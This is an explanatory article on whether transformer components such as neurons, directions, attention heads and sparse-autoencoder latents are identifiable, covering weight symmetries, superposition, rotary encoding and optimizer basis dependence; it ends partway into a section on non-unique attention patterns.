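# Identifiability of components in transformers: whether neurons, directions and features have a unique, recoverable meaning

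## What it means for a part of a transformer to be identifiable

In statistics, a model's parameter is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. Researchers apply the same concept to the parts of a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A part is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, so that a second training run would yield the same part, apart from harmless changes such as a new ordering.

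Much of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, consists of claims about single parts, such as that one neuron responds to French text or that one direction among the network's internal numbers encodes gender. But training begins from random weights, and a run with a different random seed (the number that fixes those weights and often the order of the data) ends with different weights. The second network might also have a French neuron, or it might spread the same work over forty neurons, none of which has much to do with French by itself. If so, the description of the first neuron may still be accurate for its own network, but it doesn't describe how transformers in general handle French.

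### A walk through the network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes at each position a probability for every token that could come next. The account here follows Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The network first looks up a vector for each token. That vector is the starting content of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP (feed-forward) part, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at one position in a single line:

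h_new = h_old + a + f

Here a is the output of the attention part and f is the output of the MLP. Layers only add to the stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the current position, a head computes a query vector, and for this position and every earlier one it computes a key vector. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and passes the results through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then uses them to average another set of vectors, the values, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. All the heads in a layer work in parallel, each in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

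The MLP works on one position at a time. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write its output as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. These hidden units are the neurons. Row j of W_in determines which inputs activate neuron j, and column j of W_out is the vector that neuron j adds to the stream when it is active. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

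After the last layer comes the unembedding. Every token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, its dot product with the final state of the stream is that token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. (This account leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each part, most of which researchers can absorb into the neighbouring weights.)

### Candidates for a unit of meaning

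The neuron is the smallest candidate. An attention head is larger, and a circuit may include many neurons and heads. A circuit is a subset of units and connections that a researcher believes produces a particular behaviour. A direction is a vector in activation space that a researcher proposes represents one concept, so that the further an activation extends along it, the more of the concept is present. The latents of sparse autoencoders are also directions, found by a second, smaller network.

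Neurons differ from other directions because σ acts on each one separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Word embeddings lack one, because if we multiply all of them by an invertible matrix M and the following weights by its inverse, every coordinate changes but the model computes the same function. The residual stream is similar, so the architecture doesn't distinguish its coordinate 7 from any other direction, whereas neuron 7 might at least correspond to something meaningful.

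*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to match a clean feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. Many neurons are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many unrelated features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The network may have no more features than neurons but store them along axes that don't line up with the neurons, in which case the right change of coordinates would give each feature its own axis. Or it may store more features than it has dimensions, along directions that cannot all be at right angles. This is called superposition, and no change of coordinates can then give every feature its own axis.

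Elhage, Hume and colleagues used a toy model to show how superposition can be useful. They trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. In the pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the two far features. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and the positive ones do little harm if two features are seldom active together. A space with n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions,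 but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes how a hundred neurons could represent two hundred features, if each neuron represented one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Few texts are both, so the two features sharing a neuron would rarely need to be distinguished within the same text.

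If superposition is common, neurons are the wrong place to look for single concepts, and this is the reason for the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) starts from the assumption that each activation vector x is a sum of a few vectors from a long unknown list, and trains a small network to recover the list. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives, an encoder computes

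z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. The vector z has many more entries than x, and training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most entries of z at zero, either through a penalty on the sum of their absolute values or through a rule (TopK) that keeps only the k largest. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. One column together with its activation, the matching entry of z, is a latent. The method assumes a list of true vectors and hopes to find each of them in the dictionary. Whether the activations determine such a list at all is a question of identifiability.

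### Equal predictions and equal parts

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives the classical definition of identifiability, which concerns a model's parameters: if two parameter settings θ′ and θ* give the same probability distribution, then θ′ = θ*. Neural networks don't meet this definition, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function.

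This failure doesn't matter, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and a weaker definition allows for it. A model is identifiable up to a class of changes if any two solutions that fit equally well differ only by a change in that class. Roeder and colleagues needed the class of invertible linear maps for their theorem on next-token predictors and related models. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the classes in use and arranges them in a hierarchy. Four of these classes matter most for transformers.

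Suppose a first run stores gender, g, in coordinate 7 of some layer and royalty, r, in coordinate 8, and someone concludes "coordinate 7 encodes gender". The table lists the guarantees from weakest to strongest.

| Runs agree up to | Coordinates 7 and 8 of a second run might hold | What is left of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| an invertible linear map | g + r and r | Some weighted sum of the coordinates gives gender |
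| a rotation (or reflection) | (g − r)/√2 and (g + r)/√2 | One direction carries gender, at a fixed angle to the direction for royalty |
| a signed permutation | r and −g | Some single coordinate carries gender; its number and sign vary with the run |
| nothing: exact equality | g and r | The whole claim |

Under the linear class in the first row, the direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction that changes it. In the second run, gender is coordinate 7 minus coordinate 8, so the direction for reading it is (1, −1). Changing gender without changing royalty, however, requires adding a multiple of (1, 0). These two directions are 45 degrees apart, though in the first run they were the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point in general form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Under an invertible map A, a vector v added to activations becomes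 Av, while a probe w, the set of weights used to read a property, becomes A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A, applied to w). For a rotation, the two formulas coincide. Under the linear class, "the gender direction" is therefore ambiguous until one specifies whether it is for reading or for writing, and the angle between gender and royalty depends on the run. A study that reports cosine similarities between concept directions as facts about a model already assumes at least the second row.

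Yao and colleagues find that such assumptions shift within a single analysis. Their example is Arditi and colleagues' experiment on a "refusal direction" in chat models. The experimenters added a vector to activations at its original length, and elsewhere rescaled the same vector and removed the activations' component along it. The vector's original length affects only the first operation. Both operations worked and were counted as evidence for one direction, but they test claims of different strength.

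Researchers disagree about which differences are harmless. Klabunde and colleagues recount an argument by Raghu and colleagues that any invertible linear map should count as harmless, because the next linear layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such maps affect training, and that if a layer has more dimensions than there are test inputs, this standard makes all full-rank representations equivalent. They preferred to treat only rotations as harmless. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes two classes that are not in the table. One is recovery up to reordering the coordinates and applying a separate invertible function to each, and the other is a weaker kind in which only blocks of coordinates are recoverable. For claims about meaning, the relevant class should be the one that describes how equally good solutions actually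 differ, which takes a proof or an experiment to establish.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

The comparisons so far have been between runs. Interpretability researchers often also want the parts they find to match the real factors behind the data. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work treated consistency between runs and a match to the real factors as one property, and they define the two separately.

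Take all parameter settings that minimise the expected loss, and let f_θ be the function from inputs to representations under setting θ. The representation is statistically identifiable up to a class H, with tolerance ε, if for any two such settings θ and θ′ there is a change h in H with

‖f_θ − h∘f_θ′‖ ≤ ε

This means that some permitted change brings the second run's representation to within ε of the first. The match is exact when ε = 0, and a positive ε defines near-identifiability. Structural identifiability instead compares the representation with u, the factors that generated the data. It requires every minimiser to satisfy ‖h∘f_θ − u‖ ≤ ε for some h in H.

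The tolerance ε makes the definition usable for real networks, which never match exactly, but its size has to be judged relative to the spread of the activations. An ε as large as the whole spread would make almost anything near-identifiable, so Nelson and colleagues divide their measured errors by the diameter of the representation space. They average these errors over inputs, whereas the definition bounds the error on practically every input. The definition also assumes perfect minimisers and unlimited data, neither of which is available in practice.

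Runs can all give the same answer and still be wrong. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression on nonlinear data. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true relationship is y = x². A straight line fitted by least squares to enough data will have slope 1 and intercept −1/6. The slope is statistically identifiable, even though the true curve has no single slope. The best straight line is a real fact about the data, but it is not the process that produced them.

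The same can happen with features. Elhage and Hume's group remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be only mixtures. Suppose cats and cars appear together in street photographs more often than chance would predict, and a representation varies equally with each. Principal component analysis, which returns perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, will then return "cat + car" followed by "cat − car" on any large sample. This result is correct up to a rotation, since the two directions span the right plane at the correct angle to each other, but it is consistently wrong up to a signed permutation.

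Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because runs that are all close to the truth are close to one another (for near-identifiability, the proof needs a bound on how far the changes in H can stretch distances). The converse fails, so agreement between runs is only weak evidence that they have found the true factors, although disagreement is strong evidence against that claim. In practice, only statistical identifiability can be tested directly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability for SAEs by comparing runs, because structural identifiability is impossible to evaluate without access to the true concepts. Two SAEs agree if the same signed permutation aligns both their dictionaries and their activations, each within its own tolerance.

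Some authors doubt that "true factors" is the right term. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats these factors as reference variables, used to state which distinctions an observer could recover from the available variation and assumptions. An identifiability result then determines a class of internal structures rather than a unique list of concepts. This is a weaker goal, but the cat-and-car mistake still matters, because photographs in which only the cats varied would still show that the two components were mixtures.

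### Levels at which two models can agree

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which two networks can match or differ, inspired by David Marr's levels of analysis in neuroscience. At the level of function, the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. At the level of algorithm, they also take the same computational steps; two transformers might both sort strings correctly but use different methods. At the level of representation, they contain the same information, such as the absolute position of each token. At the level of implementation, individual components do the same specialised job, so each network might have a neuron specialised for French. Similarity at each level is usually a matter of degree.

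Two models can agree in function without agreeing at other levels. Klabunde and colleagues note that models with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations, whereas different outputs imply different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. Two layers that differ by a rotation contain the same information, but their individual neurons may have nothing in common. The claim that a given neuron has a given meaning belongs to the level of implementation, where agreement is hardest to get. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different division, into circuits, representations and interpretations.

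### Matching units that have no shared order

Neuron 7 of one run has no more connection to neuron 7 of another than to any other neuron, so a comparison must first find the partners. The usual way is to feed both networks the same text and correlate activations. Gurnee and colleagues did this over 100 million tokens, computing for neurons i and j the Pearson correlation

ρ = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

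where v is a neuron's activation, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. The measure ignores differences of scale and offset. For each neuron they kept the highest correlation with any neuron of the other model. A maximum over so many candidates (the larger GPT-2 models in the study have 98,304 neurons each) can be high by luck, so they computed a baseline as well, by mixing each layer of the other model with a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation and taking the best match again. Only the excess over this baseline is a sign that the individual neurons, and not merely the space they span, correspond.

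Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, compares weights instead of activations. It works for two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network because their dictionary vectors lie in the same space. The axes of the residual streams in two separately trained transformers may not correspond, so one has to align the streams before using cosine similarity to compare their neurons' input weights.

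Picking the best match for each unit separately can assign one partner to several units. Suppose neuron A1 has similarity 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. B1 is the best match for both. Pairing A1 with B1, the highest single score, leaves A2 with B2 and a total of 1.0, while the other pairing totals 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the best total without trying all n! possibilities for n units. It first subtracts each similarity from 1, so the best assignment is now the one with the lowest total. This gives 0.1 and 0.2 for A1, and 0.15 and 0.9 for A2. It then subtracts constants from whole rows or columns, which doesn't change which assignment is best. Subtracting each row's minimum leaves 0 and 0.1 for A1, and 0 and 0.75 for A2. Subtracting 0.1 from the second column leaves 0 and 0 for A1, and 0 and 0.65 for A2. Pairing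 A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 now uses only zeros, so it is the best assignment. Larger tables need more rounds of adjustment, but the number of steps grows only as the cube of n.

An assignment of this kind always produces pairs, even between networks that have nothing in common, so only the scores of the pairs are evidence of a real match. It can also only detect reorderings. If one run puts a concept in a single neuron and another run splits it between two, the algorithm will match the single neuron to one of the two and leave the other with an unrelated partner or none.

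## Proof from the architecture: changes to the weights that leave the outputs unchanged

Some changes to a transformer's weights, called symmetries, leave its output the same on every possible input. No amount of data can distinguish two settings of the weights that differ by a symmetry, so some claims about meaning can be ruled out before training a model. Yao and colleagues state that if a change to the weights preserves the function but alters a quantity computed from the activations, that quantity is a property of the particular weights and not of the model.

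### Reordering and rescaling neurons

The MLP computes W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing W_in with P W_in, b_in with P b_in and W_out with W_out Pᵀ leaves the output unchanged. Because σ applies the same function to every hidden unit, reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). The Pᵀ in the new W_out then restores the original order. Averaging the weights of two separately trained models therefore requires aligning their neurons first.

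Other matrices g may also pass through σ. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general condition, which is that σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z) for some invertible matrix ρ(g). Replacing W_out with W_out ρ(g)⁻¹ then leaves the output unchanged. Which matrices qualify depends on the nonlinearity. For ReLU, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) whenever c is positive, so one can double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights without changing the output. With tanh, one can instead flip the signs of all these weights and the bias. GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, allows neither this rescaling nor the sign flip.

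Many recent models have a gated MLP, which computes

W_down [σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The activation of neuron j is then the product of a gate and a linear term. Multiply row j of W_up by any number c except zero, divide column j of W_down by c, and the output is unchanged. Here c can be negative. A gated neuron that reads +3 on French text in one network reads −3 in an equivalent one, so the sign of its activation has no meaning by itself, and neither does the size.

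Rotating the inputs to ReLU neurons does not generally have the same effect as rotating their outputs. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), so that they output (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, while rotating the outputs by the same angle gives (1/√2, 1/√2). The same obstacle affects *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that looks for rotations that make a model's weights easier to store at low precision. The weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the MLP's hidden units.

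### Moving a matrix between query and key

Take an attention head of width 64 in a model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The head multiplies x_m, the stream at the current position, by a 64 × 768 matrix W_Q to get the query, and it multiplies x_n, the stream at an earlier position, by W_K to get the key. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

(W_Q x_m)ᵀ (W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_n

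Suppose we replace W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with M⁻ᵀ W_K, where M is any invertible 64 × 64 matrix. The product becomes W_Qᵀ Mᵀ M⁻ᵀ W_K. The inserted matrices cancel, so every score is unchanged.

The value and output matrices allow a similar change. The head averages the vectors W_V x_n using the attention weights, then multiplies the result by W_O. The attention weights are scalars, so W_V and W_O affect the output only through their product W_O W_V, and replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible N. A head's behaviour therefore depends on two 768 × 768 matrices of rank at most 64, the QK product W_Qᵀ W_K and the OV product W_O W_V. A layer sums the outputs of its heads, so their order is as arbitrary as that of the neurons.

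François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only rotations of the queries and keys because they apply the same matrix to both. Any invertible matrix can be applied to the queries without changing the outputs if its inverse transpose is applied to the keys.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that attention has no symmetries other than these, provided that the QK and OV products have full rank (rank 64 here) and no two heads in a layer share a QK product. Random weights satisfy both conditions almost surely.

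The proof uses the theorem that if heads with different QK products have outputs that sum to zero on every input, then each of their OV products is zero. If two attention layers compute the same function, their difference is zero on every input, so every head in the first layer must have the same QK and OV products as a head in the second. Two ways of splitting the same rank-64 product into full-rank factors differ by exactly one invertible 64 × 64 matrix, which gives M and N.

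The theorem assumes that the two layers give the same outputs for every sequence of vectors, of any length. The vectors that real text produces may fill only part of the space, and then more settings of the weights could give the same outputs on text but different outputs elsewhere. If a trained head's QK product has collapsed to a lower rank, its weights can also change in more ways than the theorem describes without changing the outputs. The theorem's formula leaves out biases, which allow some further changes of this kind.

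Weights that produce the same outputs can give different angles between queries. Suppose two tokens have the queries (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every key by 3 leaves every attention score unchanged, but the queries become (3, 0) and (3, 1), which are only about 18 degrees apart. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosine similarities between queries, or between keys, are not properties of the model. Anyone who reports, based on such a cosine, that a head "represents these two tokens similarly" is describing one of many equivalent sets of weights.

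### What rotary position encoding takes away

GPT-2 encodes position by adding a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the original transformer's fixed sinusoidal vectors does not change the symmetries of attention, because it only shifts the input. Learned vectors shift the input in the same way.

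Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which is now common in large language models, works differently. It splits the 64 coordinates of a head into 32 pairs and turns each pair, like the hand of a clock, through an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. If R_n is the rotation for position n, the score between the query q at position m and the key k at position n becomes

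(R_m q)ᵀ (R_n k) = qᵀ R_{n−m} k

RoPE puts a rotation that depends on distance between the query and the key. If we insert M as before, the score becomes qᵀ Mᵀ R_{n−m} M⁻ᵀ k, which equals the old score only if Mᵀ commutes with the rotation for every distance. Because the pairs of coordinates rotate at different speeds, such a matrix cannot mix one pair with another. Within a pair, it can only rotate and scale uniformly. That leaves an angle and a scale for each pair, so the whole head has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that this list is complete for rotary attention, again outside a negligible set of weights. RoPE doesn't act between value and output, so the freedom there is unchanged.

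A rotary head is thus more identifiable than a GPT-2 head. The fastest-turning pair in one run can only correspond to the fastest-turning pair in an equivalent run, so a claim that a head uses its slow pairs to carry information about content is at least well posed. A claim about a single coordinate within a pair is still not well posed. Cosines between whole queries aren't identifiable either, because each pair can still have its own scale. The example of the stretched queries above still applies if their two coordinates come from different pairs.

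Training results give some evidence that the smaller symmetry is the right one. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) adapts an optimizer to the directions in weight space along which the model's outputs do not change. On a small transformer whose test accuracy jumped late in training, a version built for RoPE's pairwise rotations reached a final accuracy of 0.977, compared with 0.955 for a version that assumed a generic rotation. The RoPE version's results also varied half as much between seeds.

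In many large models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. *GaugeQuant* points out that all heads in a group must then share one value-output rotation. By the same argument, they must share any other invertible matrix inserted between the value and output weights, and heads can swap places only within a group, unless whole groups swap.

### Rotating the whole residual stream

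The symmetries so far each act within one layer, but the largest acts on the whole network. Let R be a rotation of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Suppose we multiply by R every token and position embedding and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream (W_O, W_out and b_out). Suppose we also multiply every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, by Rᵀ on its input side. The stream then holds Rx wherever it held x, and each matrix that reads from it computes W Rᵀ R x = W x.

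Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could take the place of R. The normalisation step before each reader narrows the choice. RMSNorm divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / rms(x)

A rotation preserves length, so rms(Rx) = rms(x), and the division commutes with R. A map that stretched some directions more than others would change the length of each vector by a different factor, which no fixed matrix could undo. (A uniform scaling is harmless, apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.)

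RMSNorm's gains don't generally commute with rotations. With gains (2, 1), for example, the vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), and a quarter turn takes that to (0, 2). If we turn first, (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the gains leave it unchanged. But a reader W always comes directly after the gains, so we can replace W with W diag(g), where diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal, and set all the gains to 1. This leaves the function unchanged, and RMSNorm without gains commutes with every rotation.

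LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the stream's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so nothing stored there reaches any later layer. Only rotations that keep that direction in place commute with LayerNorm. However, if the mean is subtracted earlier, from the embeddings and from the outputs of every writing matrix and bias, the stream always has mean zero. LayerNorm then does the same as RMSNorm, and replacing it with RMSNorm allows any rotation. LayerNorm's bias can move into the bias of the next layer.

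François and Ravera are more cautious. They write that LayerNorm, biases and elementwise MLP functions all depend on the chosen coordinates of the stream, so a general change of basis does not preserve the outputs. This is right for a general invertible map, because of the normalisation. But the biases and the MLP function do not prevent a rotation from preserving the outputs. The biases rotate along with everything else written to the stream, and σ acts on W_in x, which does not change.

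*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) tests this freedom in training. Oskin trained models of GPT-2 small's size with one fixed rotation inserted into the stream partway through the network, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. He also aligned two ordinary models from different seeds by their unembeddings and found that their frames for intermediate concepts were about 90 degrees apart, as expected for unrelated frames. Runs often failed to converge, and Oskin left those out of his averages, so the result applies only to the successful runs.

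### The count for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons and 12 heads of width 64. Every head contributes two free 64 × 64 matrices, M and N, which gives 12 × 12 × 2 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 continuous degrees of freedom. That is about 1% of the model's 124 million parameters and one twenty-fourth of the weights in its attention matrices. M and N must be invertible, but this doesn't lower the count because almost all matrices are invertible. The table lists the two halves of this total separately, along with some freedoms the total omits.

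| Part of GPT-2 small | Free change | Amount of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of one layer | Reordering | 3,072! orders, about 10^9381 |
| Heads of one layer | Reordering | 12! orders, or 479,001,600 |
| Queries and keys, all heads | An invertible matrix per head | 589,824 dimensions |
| Values and outputs, all heads | An invertible matrix per head | 589,824 dimensions |
| Key biases, all heads | A shift per head | 9,216 dimensions |
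| Residual stream | A rotation that keeps (1, …, 1) in place | 293,761 dimensions |

*Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) mentions that the key bias can be shifted without changing the outputs. Adding a vector δ to every key adds the same number, q·δ, to all the scores of a query q, and adding a constant to all the inputs of a softmax doesn't change its output. The figure for the residual stream assumes that the embedding and unembedding matrices can differ. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, but folding the final LayerNorm gains into the unembedding alone makes them differ, so the full rotation generally produces a network with two separate matrices.

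The table may be incomplete. The two theorems identify all the changes that preserve the function for attention alone. For a whole transformer block, which combines attention, MLP and normalisation, Tran, Vo and colleagues list changes that are sufficient to preserve the function, but they don't claim to have found all of them. Their list omits the positive rescaling of neurons, which also preserves the function because their block uses ReLU. Kozyra and Bronstein wrote a program that derives from a model's code every reordering of coordinates that the program's rules permit, and they too warn that other changes may preserve the function. Zhao and colleagues describe the full group of symmetries as often difficult to characterise. None of these works proves that a list is complete for a whole block, so the known symmetries give only a lower bound on how much is arbitrary.

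### Privileged axes, and what symmetry leaves open

The weight changes that leave a transformer's outputs unchanged differ across its three main sites. Inside a head, queries, keys and values are determined only up to an invertible linear map, and RoPE further restricts the maps allowed for queries and keys. The residual stream is determined up to a rotation. Neurons are determined up to reordering, plus some rescaling and sign changes that depend on the nonlinearity. None of the changes described here alters angles between directions in the residual stream, so the cosine between two concept directions in one model's stream is meaningful, whereas the maps allowed inside a head can change the cosine between two queries.

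Only the neurons have a privileged basis, so only their individual coordinates are preserved by weight changes that leave the outputs unchanged. The architecture singles out just one direction in the residual stream, the one that LayerNorm discards. Coordinate 138 of the stream could still encode sentiment in a particular trained model, but the reason would have to come from training.

A privileged basis makes it possible for features to align with neurons, but superposition is a reason they may not. Symmetry arguments also only identify solutions that are equally good. Two training runs may reach solutions that no reordering of neurons or other symmetry connects. For example, one model may represent French with a single neuron, while in the other the representation is spread across forty. Symmetry arguments can't predict which of these solutions training will reach, or how often.

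### Why training may single out axes anyway

Training with Adam, the standard optimizer, can depend on the choice of coordinates even where the network's function doesn't. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and of the gradient's square (v), and changes the weight in proportion to −m/√v. Suppose two weights have the gradient (10, 1). Gradient descent moves them in the direction −(10, 1). Adam's first step divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, so it moves them in the direction −(1, 1), almost 40 degrees away. If we described the same two weights in rotated coordinates, with one axis along the gradient, Adam would move them along that axis, as gradient descent does.

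In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) state as a theorem that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is equivariant under rotations, while Adam is equivariant only under permutations. Equivariance under rotations means that rotating the problem rotates the whole training path with it. Adam's equivariance extends to signed permutations, because squaring a gradient removes its sign.

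Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested a consequence of this on a problem with a known answer. The model had to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from random linear measurements, too few to determine the matrix without knowing its rank. It wrote its guess as a product UVᵀ, which, like a QK product, stays the same when one rotation acts on both factors. Singh ran nine optimizers with three seeds each until they fitted the measurements almost perfectly. Four of them (gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo, and a "scalar" version of Adam with one shared step size) are equivariant under rotations. The other five, including Adam, treat coordinates separately. The recovery error (the distance from the hidden matrix relative to its size) was at most 0.313 in every run with an equivariant optimizer and at least 0.337 in every other run. Adam averaged 0.570 and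 its scalar version 0.201.

Broken symmetry explains only part of that gap. Singh tested a version of Adam that shares step sizes along each row of U and V, which restores equivariance but keeps the steps uneven between rows. Its error was 0.461. By this measure, about 30% of the gap comes from dependence on the basis and the rest from the uneven steps themselves. The two groups of methods were also less clearly separated in other settings. Shampoo with a fixed damping setting did worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes, and signum, a coordinate-wise method that uses only the signs of averaged gradients, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough.

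Singh's second experiment used a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, trained on addition modulo 47. He made two copies that computed exactly the same function, but in one he applied a random rotation to each head's query and key matrices. He then trained both on the same data in the same order. Under SGD and scalar Adam, they continued to compute the same function, up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than a control pair that differed only by a perturbation of one part in ten million. At the end of training, their QK products, which no symmetry can change, differed by 56% in relative size. The choice of coordinates had no effect on the initial loss, but it changed the function Adam learned. This is a single-author preprint, and the largest network in the attention test had the width of GPT-2 small.

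Two other groups rotated the coordinates in which Adam works without changing the network. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, computed gradients as usual, rotated them, let Adam compute its update from the rotated gradients, and rotated the update back. With one random rotation across all parameters, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained 16% more slowly and a small vision transformer 96% more slowly. Rotations within single layers slowed training less, and ResNet-50, an image network without attention, was hardly affected. Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-2 trained much more slowly with Adam on a rotated loss. It was slower even than with a variant of SGD that adapts one step size for all weights together, although Adam adapts a separate one for each weight. They link the slowdown to the second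 derivatives of the loss, whose absolute values had a larger sum after the rotation.

Adam works better in the ordinary coordinates than in random ones, but it works better still in some others. When Maes and colleagues rotated the coordinates using the singular vectors of each layer's gradient, GPT-2 trained faster than without rotation. *ARO* (2026) computes its rotations differently and uses rotations from singular vectors as a baseline. On a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, both kinds of rotation lowered the loss, and ARO's generally lowered it more. Both also had a larger effect than the choice among four basic update rules.

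The argument extends to the residual stream by inference. Each entry of W_in connects one stream coordinate to one neuron, so an optimizer with a separate step size for every entry also treats the stream's coordinates separately. The learned gains do the same under any optimizer, because they are present during training and are folded into the weights only afterwards, for analysis. If a model used RMSNorm without gains, started from weights drawn with no preferred direction, and was trained by gradient descent, solutions that differ by a rotation of the stream would be equally likely, and a coordinate could be special only by chance. With Adam, this is guaranteed only for solutions that differ by a signed permutation of the coordinates, so training could favor special coordinates but need not.

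These experiments measured training speed and the solutions reached, not whether single stream coordinates come to carry concepts, so they don't show how much of that room training uses. One result from Maes and colleagues suggests a weak effect on the reading side. Rotations among the weights that lead into the same unit did no significant harm, and GPT-2 improved slightly. In W_in, those weights read different stream coordinates. But the rotations also covered the writing matrices, where the weights leading into one unit come from different neurons or different coordinates of the heads, so the test cannot separate the effect of the stream's axes from that of the others.

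## Proof from linear algebra: whether attention patterns and token vectors can be read uniquely

Researchers often draw an attention pattern as a grid of words and read a large attention weight as a sign that one word mattered to another. Replacing a head's query, key, value and output matrices with equivalent ones does not affect this reading, because every attention weight stays the same. But even when the network's weights and the input are fixed, different attention patterns can give a head the same output. When they do, the output cannot be used to tell them apart.

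### One output, many patterns

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) derived this from the shapes of the matrices in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. For an input of n tokens, let A be an attention head's n × n matrix of attention weights, with one row for each position, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors after multiplication by the output matrix. The head's output is AT, so each position receives a weighted sum of the rows of T.

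T has n rows, but its rank cannot exceed the width of the head, which is 64 in the models discussed here. If n is larger than 64, some rows of T are linear combinations of others, so uT = 0 for some nonzero vectors u. These vectors lie in the left null space of T, which has at least n − 64 dimensions. Adding such a u to a row a of the attention matrix changes the weights but not the output, because (a + u)T = aT.

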